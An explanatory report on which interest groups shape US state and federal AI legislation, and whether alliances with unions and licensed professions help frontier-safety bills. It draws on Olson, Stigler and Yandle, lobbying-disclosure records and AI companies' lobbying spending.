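# Which interest groups drive AI legislation, and whether protecting jobs and professions helps safety

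## Interest groups, AI bills and the question of job protection

AI legislation governs how companies build artificial intelligence systems and how people and organisations use them. In the United States, much of it comes from the states. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and enacted almost 150.

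Interest groups try to pass, change or stop most bills that make progress. They include technology companies and their investors, trade unions, medical and legal associations, child-safety campaigners and donors who fund work on AI catastrophe. An interest group is anyone who uses their resources to influence legislators in pursuit of their aims, whether they are a chip company or a donor who fears human extinction.

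Unions and licensed professions often seek occupational protection, meaning laws that limit the replacement of workers by AI or reserve tasks for people. They have members in many districts and long experience with legislatures, so they look like useful allies for anyone who wants laws against catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. Their political usefulness is a separate question from whether the job rules they win make a catastrophe less likely. For example, a law that keeps chatbots out of psychotherapy might win support for a safety bill but do nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

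### Three kinds of AI bill

Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media use the label "AI legislation" for bills on deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. They sort bills by the harm, the design of the remedy, and where the targeted actor sits on a chain from chip makers to end users. For the politics of jobs, it is enough to sort bills more coarsely, by what they regulate.

Frontier bills regulate the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It targets catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind listed in the law. Safety researchers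 and their donors are the natural supporters of frontier bills, and developers and investors are the natural opponents. The bills impose duties directly on only a few companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts this as an advantage because a state can monitor a handful of firms without a large new bureaucracy.

Use bills address how AI is applied to workers or consumers. Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with risk-management programmes and impact assessments. California's SB 947, a union-backed bill on automated decisions at work, is also a use bill. Civil-rights groups, consumer groups and unions tend to favour such bills. Employers, lenders and software vendors, who far outnumber frontier developers, tend to oppose them.

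Task-reservation bills determine who may do a task at all. AI therapy bans are the clearest example. They build on professional licensing, which allows only holders of a state licence to do certain work or use certain titles. The profession supports the bill, often with patient advocates, and companies selling the automated service oppose it. Clients who would have liked a cheaper service seldom take part in the debate.

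One bill can contain clauses from two of these categories, and some job protections don't fit neatly into any of them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects singers by extending an artist's publicity rights to AI-generated voices, so it uses a property right to protect an occupation. Curl and Rozenshtein describe it as an early and narrow attempt to deal with AI's economic effects.

### Why some groups lobby and others do not

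The economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it. When a lobby wins a law, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing. A self-interested member therefore does best to let the others pay, and if all of them reason this way, no lobby forms.

Small groups can escape the free-rider problem. Olson (2008), in the dictionary article *collective action*, explains that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of what one member's effort wins for all, while in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Suppose a law is worth $100 million in total to a group, and the campaign for it costs $1 million. If the group is ten equal firms, each stands to gain $10 million, so any one of them could pay for the entire campaign and still come out $9 million ahead.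 If the group is a million workers, each stands to gain $100. No worker will fund the campaign alone, and a worker who contributes $5 barely changes the odds and gets the $100 anyway if the law passes.

Large groups get round this with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that apply to individual members. Unions have made membership a condition of the job. The American Medical Association offered doctors help against malpractice suits and a journal they needed. Many states required every practising lawyer to join the bar association. The lobbying power of such bodies is a by-product of these incentives. Doctors and lawyers usually organise before workers form unions, and skilled workers before unskilled ones, while consumers and the unemployed hardly organise at all.

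Business organizes more easily because it is divided into small groups. Olson cites figures showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal-products industry had fewer than twenty members. A single industry is strong on the question that matters most to it, but business as a whole has the same trouble organizing as any other large group, so Olson did not conclude that business always wins.

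Olson's theory implies that some groups affected by AI will lobby far more than others. The few frontier developers have strong reasons to lobby on frontier bills. Unions and professional bodies organised long ago for reasons unrelated to AI, and can now use their staff and dues to lobby on it. But they represent people who already have the job, and Olson noted that people who want to enter a closed profession almost never have an organisation of their own. Everyone is a potential victim of a catastrophe, and on Olson's logic such a large, unorganised group should have no lobby. It has one because donors pay for it, and Olson conceded that his theory is not much use for studying philanthropic organisations.

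### Regulation as something groups compete for

Organised groups often prefer a favourable rule to a cash subsidy. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler explained that an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer the subsidy attracts, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out holds its value. He argued that, "as a rule", an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He expected industries and occupations to seek control over entry, power over substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices, as well as money.

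His examples of groups fighting a substitute are the most relevant to AI, because a therapy chatbot competes with therapists much as margarine competes with butter. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes against labour-saving materials. When trucks began to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks serving two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the train.

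Stigler also asked which occupations manage to get licences, and he expected the opposition to matter a good deal. When a profession serves the public at large, each customer bears too little of the cost of licensing to find it worth fighting. When an occupation's members work for a few employers, those employers will oppose it. His data leaned that way. Businesses employed members of licensed occupations less often than members of unlicensed ones, and vets, whose customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Stigler admitted that the statistics were weak, and more than half the coefficients in his main licensing regressions were not significant. Still, his reasoning predicts that a bill reserving therapy for human therapists should meet less organised resistance than a bill on how employers manage their staff.

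In 1976 Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, amended Stigler's theory, which can seem, on a quick reading, to imply that the regulated industry wins everything. In Peltzman's version, a politician who wants votes grants favours to producers only until the next favour would lose more support among those who pay for it than it would gain among those who receive it. The law therefore settles somewhere between the two sides' demands. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture", which readers now attach to Stigler's article, does not appear in it.

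A rule can also favour an industry's larger firms without being designed to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects evidence from studies of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without reducing their sales, burdened small firms more, and made the market for web-technology vendors more concentrated. None of these studies measured the gain in privacy. The same source draws the political lesson that nobody lobbies for benefits that don't appear in anyone's accounts, although firms do lobby against the costs that appear in theirs. Safety law is an extreme case, because a catastrophe that was prevented doesn't appear in any accounts.

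Ball applies this argument to AI and opposes a central AI regulator partly because many groups would lobby it, some of them to require that licensed professionals review what AI systems produce.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and traded votes

Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that much costly regulation survives because one group supplies a public reason for it while another has money at stake. The two groups never need to meet. His example was Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without competition. Yandle wrote that industry and labour both look to regulators to protect them from rivals, new technology and anything else that threatens profits or jobs.

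Yandle later applied the idea to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published by Reason. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Yandle wrote that the request might be altruistic, but that a government-sheltered market could also let OpenAI, as a first mover, influence the standards its rivals must meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to the whole field. It describes sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, engaged in rent-seeking (using politics to gain income at others' expense without producing anything of value).

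That account identifies a motive, which is not evidence that anyone acted on it. It predicts that large developers will support strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Frontier bills don't fit this prediction well, because a law that covers only the biggest developers imposes costs on the supposed bootleggers and exempts their smaller rivals. But Ball warns that today's frontier threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that might lack the means to comply.

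In job protection, the same person often has both the bootlegger's financial motive and the Baptist's moral one. A nurse can sincerely believe that an AI triage system endangers patients and also want to keep nursing well paid. The financial motive does not show that the belief about patient safety is wrong.

Bootleggers and Baptists want the same law, whereas logrolling is a trade between people who want different things, in which they exchange support on one bill or clause for support on another. Stigler's reasoning shows why legislators need logrolling. Representatives can't stay in office by pleasing voters who are each mildly opposed to some farm subsidy or import quota, so they have to assemble groups that care intensely about something.

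In a hypothetical three-member legislature, the first legislator gains 5 from a frontier-audit bill and the second gains 5 from a nurse-protection bill. Each bill leaves each of the other two legislators 1 worse off, so it would fail by two votes to one on its own. If the two sponsors vote for each other's bill, both pass, leaving each sponsor 4 ahead and the third legislator 2 behind. If each bill instead left the third legislator 10 worse off, the same trade would still go through, but the three together would be 12 worse off. Trading votes with unions (logrolling) could therefore carry a safety bill that would otherwise fail, but any harm the union's bill does to people outside the deal would come with it.

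### Ideas, voters and shocks

The main objection to all this is that legislators are more than brokers, since they also have convictions, read the polls and react to disasters. Peltzman came to see part of the problem. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he grants that capture fits trucking and occupational licensing, Stigler's own cases, but points out that a wave of "social regulation", most prominently environmental rules, was already under way when Stigler wrote. The theory has therefore done best on occupational licensing, which includes task-reservation bills, and worst on environmental law, which frontier bills more closely resemble.

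Yandle also left room for outsiders. He listed new information and technological change among the things that upset a settled bargain, and insisted that people and their ideas make a difference. But Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* observes that his 1983 model leaves out voters, who get angry. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that salience can produce overreaction in some areas and neglect in others. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation running from the printing press to ChatGPT, and also argues, with Stigler and Olson, that the big technology firms are likely to shape the resulting rules. These two claims are compatible, because a scare can ensure that a law passes while organised groups decide much of its content.

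*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence that party ideas matter. It analyses 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Among proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent of mentions concerned enabling or investing in the technology, 21.8 per cent regulating or restricting it, 20.6 per cent training, and only 2.3 per cent compensation for those who lose out. The radical left most clearly favoured restriction. Social democrats leaned towards adoption despite their ties to workers. The radical right did too, even though earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. Parties that simply represented their voters' economic interests would not take these positions. However, a speech commits a party to little, and even in 2026 less than one per cent of speeches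 discussed AI and work together, so most of these positions have yet to be tested in an organised fight over a bill.

Steven Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that legislators may lose the power to regulate AI before they learn what good regulation looks like. They learn mostly by watching the technology in use, and meanwhile the industry grows and becomes an interest group. He argues that a group's strength depends on how many votes it can deliver, whether those votes are in the right places, how sympathetic the public finds it, and how much money it has. He cites crypto as a warning, because its firms turned enormous market valuations into the largest political contributions of the 2024 US election cycle. He suggests giving a chosen agency authority over AI early, or keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs and a popular message.

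Callander's chapter is a short theoretical sketch of a race between only two competitors, with no data on AI bills. Unions and professions were strong before the AI industry existed. They have many members and often public sympathy, which are hard to buy. Frontier-safety advocates have donors but few members. The best theoretical case for an alliance between the two groups is that each has something on Callander's list that the other lacks.

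### Where a bill can change

Several groups of people shape a US state bill, which starts as the sponsor's draft. (In California, the legislator is called the author, and "sponsor" means an outside organisation behind the bill.) Groups that help with the drafting get their terms into the bill without having to win an amendment. Their influence is hard to trace because there is no earlier public version to compare the bill with.

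The bill then goes to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject. Its members can rewrite the bill, reject it or never schedule it, so lobbyists concentrate there. Yandle cites research finding that the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against firms headquartered in the districts of the members of Congress who oversaw it.

Appropriations committees then consider what the bill would cost the state. In California they place bills above a cost threshold on a "suspense file" and decide them in bulk at a rapid hearing, usually without giving reasons, so a bill can die there with no recorded argument against it. If the bill reaches the floor, the whole chamber votes on it and may amend it again. A bill that passes goes through much the same process in the other chamber. Members have the most room to trade votes on the floor, because every member votes on every bill there.

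Once a bill passes the legislature, the governor can veto it, as Virginia's governor did with a bill similar to Colorado's AI Act. The threat of a veto also leads legislators to cut bills down beforehand to what they think the governor will sign. In New York, governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes amendments. Legislatures can also delay a law after it is signed, as Colorado's did when it put off its AI Act until at least June 2026.

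### Strengthening, dilution and crowding out

Frontier-safety provisions are legal duties, such as audits or incident reports, aimed at catastrophic risk. A union or profession can affect them in three ways.

The constituency strengthens such a provision if it makes the provision stricter or more likely to pass. Good evidence would be a penalty that increased between two versions of a bill after a union asked for the increase, or votes for the bill from union allies who had earlier opposed it. A union's name on a letter of support is much weaker evidence, because the sponsor may already have had the votes.

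Dilution means that the constituency weakens the provision. The text might show a narrower definition, a dropped audit or a duty reduced to a recommendation, and the record would have to connect the change to the group's demands or to a bargain with it. Dilution can also happen without anyone on the labour side wanting it. If a job clause leads employers to oppose the bill and the sponsor drops the audit to appease them, the clause has diluted the bill even though the union never objected to audits.

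A job bill crowds out a safety bill when the safety bill stalls because the job bill took up the attention or political capital it needed. The text of the bills does not show this, and a growing number of job bills does not prove it. Evidence would be a legislator who shelved one bill to save the other, or a governor's office that agreed to sign only one of the two.

Researchers have mostly tested the reverse worry, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study by Hoes and Gilardi, which found that exposure to existential-risk narratives raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that attention is not always zero-sum, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and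 fake content during the extinction debate. These findings are reasons not to assume that one issue crowds out the other, but they do not rule it out in a legislature, where the number of bills a committee will hear before its deadline matters more than a person's capacity to worry about two things. It is also quite possible that a job bill and a safety bill have different supporters and opponents and do not affect each other.

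## What lobbying records and coalition letters can prove

To show that a union or a company changed a bill, a researcher has to know what the group asked for and when, and then find the change in the bill's text. Most lobbying registers are a poor source for this because lobbyists must disclose who paid them and which bills they worked on, but usually not what they asked for.

### US federal disclosures

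Federal lobbyists file a report every quarter. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they list general issue areas, specific issues with bill numbers, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists who did the work. They also give one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, but don't divide it by issue. They don't have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill.

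Lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue, and the usual error is to count a firm's whole lobbying budget as AI lobbying. If a company reports $3 million and lists taxes, immigration, cloud contracts and one AI bill, the report shows only that the company lobbied on AI and spent $3 million on all its lobbying. The AI share could be $50,000 or $2.5 million. Counting the lobbyists listed under each issue is a little better, although one of them may have mentioned AI in a single phone call.

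Lobbying totals are also hard to add up and compare across filings. A company must include the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade-association dues that goes to lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees as income, so adding their filings to the company's counts that money twice. Companies can also choose between the lobbying law's definitions, which exclude payments to the media for advertisements urging citizens to contact Congress, and the tax code's, which require them to include grassroots campaigns and lobbying of state officials. A company that uses the tax-code definitions and fights a state bill can therefore appear to have spent more on federal lobbying than it did.

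Some people who lobby never appear in lobbying records. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A small advocacy group can stay below these limits and still supply a senator's office with draft language.

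The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of lobbying filings every year. For its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO reviewed 101 quarterly reports, interviewing the filers and asking for documents. It estimated from this sample that, across 71,497 reports, filers could document the income or expenses in 94 per cent and the full list of lobbyists in 80 per cent. The filings that exist therefore look fairly reliable, but the law does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying.

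### The California and New York registers

California's lobbying firms and their clients also report quarterly. They list only bills they "actively lobbied", meaning that someone contacted an official to influence the bill or had instructions to do so. Bills they only monitored don't belong on the list, so a listing is reasonable evidence of effort. The payments are as hard to interpret as those in the federal reports. In a sample form in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), a fictional firm earns $9,000 from a care providers' association for work on three bills, including AB 268, and $10,000 from a company for work on AB 268 and one other bill. Together, the two clients might have spent anywhere from a few hundred dollars to nearly $19,000 on AB 268, and they might have been on opposite sides.

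California's Fair Political Practices Commission requires filers to report what they pay to urge other people to contact officials, which federal filers can omit. But the reports arrive late. Groups spent over $100 million in each of the third quarters of 2019 and 2020, when legislators were taking their final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 459 (Allen)* (2021), an analysis of a bill to tighten the rules, includes a complaint from the bill's author that the public sees these reports only after the legislature and the governor have made their decisions.

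Filers give a bill's number without the legislative session, according to the California Target Book, a political reference service, so a search for SB 53 can return filings about an unrelated SB 53 from another session.

New York requires more detail about whom lobbyists contacted. They must name individual officials as well as offices and legislative bodies, under regulations described by Best Lawyers. But they report only the bill number, not their position on the bill, according to *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany. Montana, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Colorado do require positions. In Colorado, clients report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or just monitoring a bill, so its register is a much better source on the Colorado AI Act than New York's would be on a similar bill. A New York bill to require positions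 passed only the Senate in 2026, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026).

New York also makes some lobbying groups disclose their funders, but the statute exempts registered charities with 501(c)(3) tax status. The exemption can hide the donors to a safety charity as easily as the donors to a company-funded one.

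### Support lists, witness slips and coalition letters

Positions are easier to find in the analyses that California's committee staff write for each hearing. Staff list the supporters and opponents, usually from letters that groups submit through an online portal the public can't see. The news site CalMatters (2026) asked the Assembly for the letters it had received between 1 January and 10 February, and got them in May, when many of the bills had died, advanced or changed substantially. Two bills that would have put the letters online never got a hearing.

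The analyses are therefore often the best public record, although Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters that some committee staff slant them. A list of names also leaves out most of what the letters contain, so an organisation that wrote three pages of proposed amendments looks the same as one that signed a form letter. The lists are more useful when compared from one hearing to the next. If a business group moves from "oppose" to "neutral" after an amendment, the amendment probably met some of its demands.

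Illinois lets anyone file a witness slip online before a committee hearing, for themselves or for an organisation. The slip records whether the filer supports the bill, opposes it or takes no position, but filers don't have to give reasons. Slips are public, and people can file them on amendments as well as bills, so it can be easy to see when a filer changes sides. The number of slips is a poor measure of public opinion or strength, because a union or trade association can email its members a link and collect hundreds in an afternoon.

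A signature on a coalition letter is weak evidence of influence, because signing takes little effort and a group may sign only because an ally asked it to. U.S. House of Representatives guidance on federal lobbying rules distinguishes between active and passive participants in a lobbying campaign. An organisation is active if it helps to choose lobbyists, set priorities or design strategy, and passive if it only pays dues, attends general meetings or occasionally offers expertise. By that standard, a letter with forty signatures may have three active participants, and evidence about those three matters far more than the other thirty-seven names.

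### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a register of organisations that lobby them. Companies and trade associations give an estimated range for their yearly lobbying costs, which, as in Washington, covers everything they lobby on. They also list the staff involved and the main EU laws they are trying to influence. Non-commercial organisations instead report their total budget and main sources of funding. Comparing a company's lobbying costs with a charity's total budget therefore makes the charity look like a far bigger lobbyist than it is.

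Commissioners, senior officials and members of the Parliament also publish their meetings with lobbyists. An entry gives the date, the organisation and the subject, but generally not what the organisation asked for. Researchers look for that in position papers and replies to public consultations.

### How researchers infer influence

The most direct way to trace a group's influence on a bill is to compare successive versions of the bill with the group's dated requests. Suppose a hospital association writes to a bill's author on 3 April asking for "self-assessment" in place of "audit", and the version of 20 April makes that change. This is good evidence of the association's influence, but the researcher still has to check whether other groups asked for the same thing and whether the author had announced the change before the letter arrived. Software can help trace wording across states. *An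 Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes work by Pham and colleagues at the ACLU and Brown University, who compared 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions for similarity and reused model language. Shared wording is evidence of a common source, but it doesn't show who persuaded each legislator to use it.

Preference attainment measures how close the final text comes to what a group asked for. Suppose a researcher scores audit duties from 0 (none) to 10 (a public independent audit every year). A developer wants 2 and a union wants 5. The draft scores 8 and the final law scores 5, which is 3 points from the developer's position and exactly what the union wanted. The union does best on this measure even if it never contacted anyone and the committee settled on 5 because the governor would sign nothing stricter. The measure therefore doesn't separate influence from luck. Groups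 also exaggerate their demands when they expect to bargain, which makes them look less successful than they were.

Researchers can also compare similar bills backed by different coalitions. If two states consider nearly identical frontier AI bills and unions back only one, any difference in outcome might be due to the unions. It might also be due to the governor, the party in control or the number of AI companies in the state. There are too few frontier bills to separate these causes, so the comparison can only suggest that a coalition had an effect.

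All these methods can miss influence that needs no lobbying. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models an agency that wants regulation of strength *x*<sub>A</sub> and an industry that wants none. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry can then spend effort *e* to weaken it by that amount. This costs the industry α*e*² and the agency β*e*, for example in hearings and lawsuits. If each side does the best it can given how the other will respond, the final strength of regulation is *x*<sub>A</sub> − β/(2α).

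Suppose, with invented numbers, that *x*<sub>A</sub> is 10 and α is 1. If β is 4, the final strength and the industry's effort are both 8. If β is 16, both fall to 2. If β is 20, the agency proposes a rule that leaves the industry effectively unregulated, and the industry doesn't lobby at all. A lobbying register would then show the least activity where the industry got everything it wanted. The model is about agencies, but a bill's author who expects a hard fight has a similar reason to make concessions in the first draft.

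### What studies of influence have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, 13 by advocacy, 10 through academia and nine by managing information. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. These numbers count experts' opinions, so they can't establish how often capture happened, but they are a useful guide to where to look. Agenda-setting, the channel mentioned most often, barely appears in any lobbying register.

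*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach traces how they presented some kinds of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. The testimony is decent evidence about who got to frame the problem, but it cannot establish that a senator would otherwise have written a different bill.

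In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested a more specific worry, that companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They collected public comments on 40 requests for input on AI from 10 federal agencies. After dropping short comments, near-duplicates and unusable files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

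Universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters of all types commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations, and those 38 included universities and civil-society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their results show that universities did so far more. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64 per cent of their citations to their own research.

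The study gives good reason to doubt that companies capture AI regulators through the volume of evidence in public comments alone. It doesn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, and companies can also influence regulators in other ways, including private meetings. Because it removed near-duplicate comments, it also undercounts mass campaigns, including those about protecting jobs, which are one of the main things a union can organise. One comment it removed was a template letter in which animation workers warn that AI companies' copyright demands threaten their jobs.

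Studies of other federal rules differ on how much influence interest groups have. Tran and colleagues review work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also review later computational studies, which found at best weak links between what groups requested and what they got. Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's reply to a group is therefore weak evidence that the group got anything.

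### Expected safety value

Even good evidence that an ally changed a bill leaves open whether the change was worth it. A simple way to compare versions of a bill is:

**Expected safety value = chance of enactment × strictness × chance of surviving later repeal or preemption**

Strictness here means how much the frontier-safety provisions would reduce catastrophic risk while in force, with the sponsor's original draft set at 100. The chance of survival is the chance that the provisions stay in force once they become law. Job clauses add to strictness only if they themselves reduce catastrophic risk.

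Suppose a senator has a bill that requires yearly audits of frontier developers. A union federation offers to support it if the senator adds a duty to warn workers before AI-related layoffs. The clause wins votes but angers employers, and the senator calms them by making the audits less frequent. All the numbers below are invented.

| Version | Chance of enactment | Strictness | Chance of survival | Expected value |
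|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the union | 30% | 100 | 70% | 21.0 |
| With the union | 50% | 70 | 70% | 24.5 |
| With the union, and employers lobby Congress for preemption | 50% | 70 | 55% | 19.3 |

In the second row, the alliance is worth making as long as strictness is at least 60. In the third row, the same alliance makes things worse, because employers who had ignored the audit bill now want Congress to override it.

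The answer also depends heavily on how much the union raised the chance of enactment. If it raised the chance only from 30 to 35 per cent, the version in the second row would be worth about 17, less than the original bill. This factor is the hardest to estimate, because a researcher can judge strictness by reading the bill texts but can't observe what would have happened to the same bill without the union.

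The formula covers one bill at a time, so to account for crowding out, we have to include the value lost on other bills. If negotiating the layoff clause used up the committee time for a second safety bill worth 5 on the same scale, the senator gave up 26 in expected value to get 24.5.

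## The money of technology companies, investors and safety donors

AI companies and their investors spend money on lobbyists in Washington and state capitals, and on elections. Their lobbying grew quickly in 2026, but the election spending was new, and much of it came from people who want stricter safety laws.

### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The AI labs spend less but are catching up. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, after nearly tripling its spending, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, after nearly doubling its own. Google spent about $6.5 million and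 Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The watchdog POGO's review of the filings, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, also reports that the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

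Comparisons of these totals can be unreliable. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two labs together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply that all three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. That leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia, which Anthropic could have exceeded only if OpenAI had spent less than $0.3 million. The two counts may treat the fees of outside lobbying firms differently.

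Higher spending does not necessarily mean more opposition to regulation. Anthropic, which wants more regulation than OpenAI does, spent over 50% more than OpenAI in the first six months of the year. That spending alone shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

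### Lobbying in Albany and Sacramento

The best-documented state campaign is the one against New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. In 2025 the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms that lobby in Albany and around the state. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites state records of the contracts. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions.

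The network also spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 of that on Google ads about RAISE, which viewers saw more than six million times. In some Facebook ads, it told people that the bill was bad for start-ups and gave them a form letter to send to the governor. In ads on X, it warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs", so the industry was also campaigning on job protection.

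Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on similar bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Gounardes told Transformer that the lobbying was the most intense he had seen since social media companies fought his children's safety bill two years earlier. Hochul negotiated changes to the act and signed it in December 2025. The American Innovators Network's known spending was less than a twentieth of what one super PAC network later spent against Bores.

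California's lobbying reports don't divide payments by bill, so there is no equivalent figure for Sacramento. The reports also wouldn't capture political favours, which may have decided the best-known fight there. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its supporters, suggests that the technology investor Ron Conway influenced the veto. Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021, had helped to organise the industry behind that campaign, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This explanation is the losing side's guess, and the blog's author admits to not fully understanding Conway's reasons.

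### What each company wants

Technology companies disagreed over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic criticised an early version before backing the amended one. Anthropic has since endorsed other state bills. It also funds a group that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

At the other end, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz fund a campaign for light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. Meta also objects to differing state laws but campaigns in the states. When it launched a super PAC for state races, its vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations," Quartz reported. The trade associations usually argue that a particular bill won't work. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the RAISE Act had no clear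 policy rationale and no demonstrated urgency.

OpenAI has moved the furthest, though it has wanted federal rules all along. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency that could grant or refuse licences for powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* now describes OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as preferring the same industry-friendly federal frameworks.

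### Do large developers back safety law to burden rivals?

If safety laws protected the largest developers from smaller competitors, those developers should have supported SB 1047, but three of them opposed it. The thresholds in frontier laws don't fit that claim well either. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with revenue of $20 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

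A revenue threshold does not fully answer the charge, because compliance takes a larger share of revenue from a challenger just above the threshold than from a much bigger company. If complying cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $20 billion. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed had no revenue test. It covered anyone who had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Transformer pointed out that this would include developers with no revenue, probably among them Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence.

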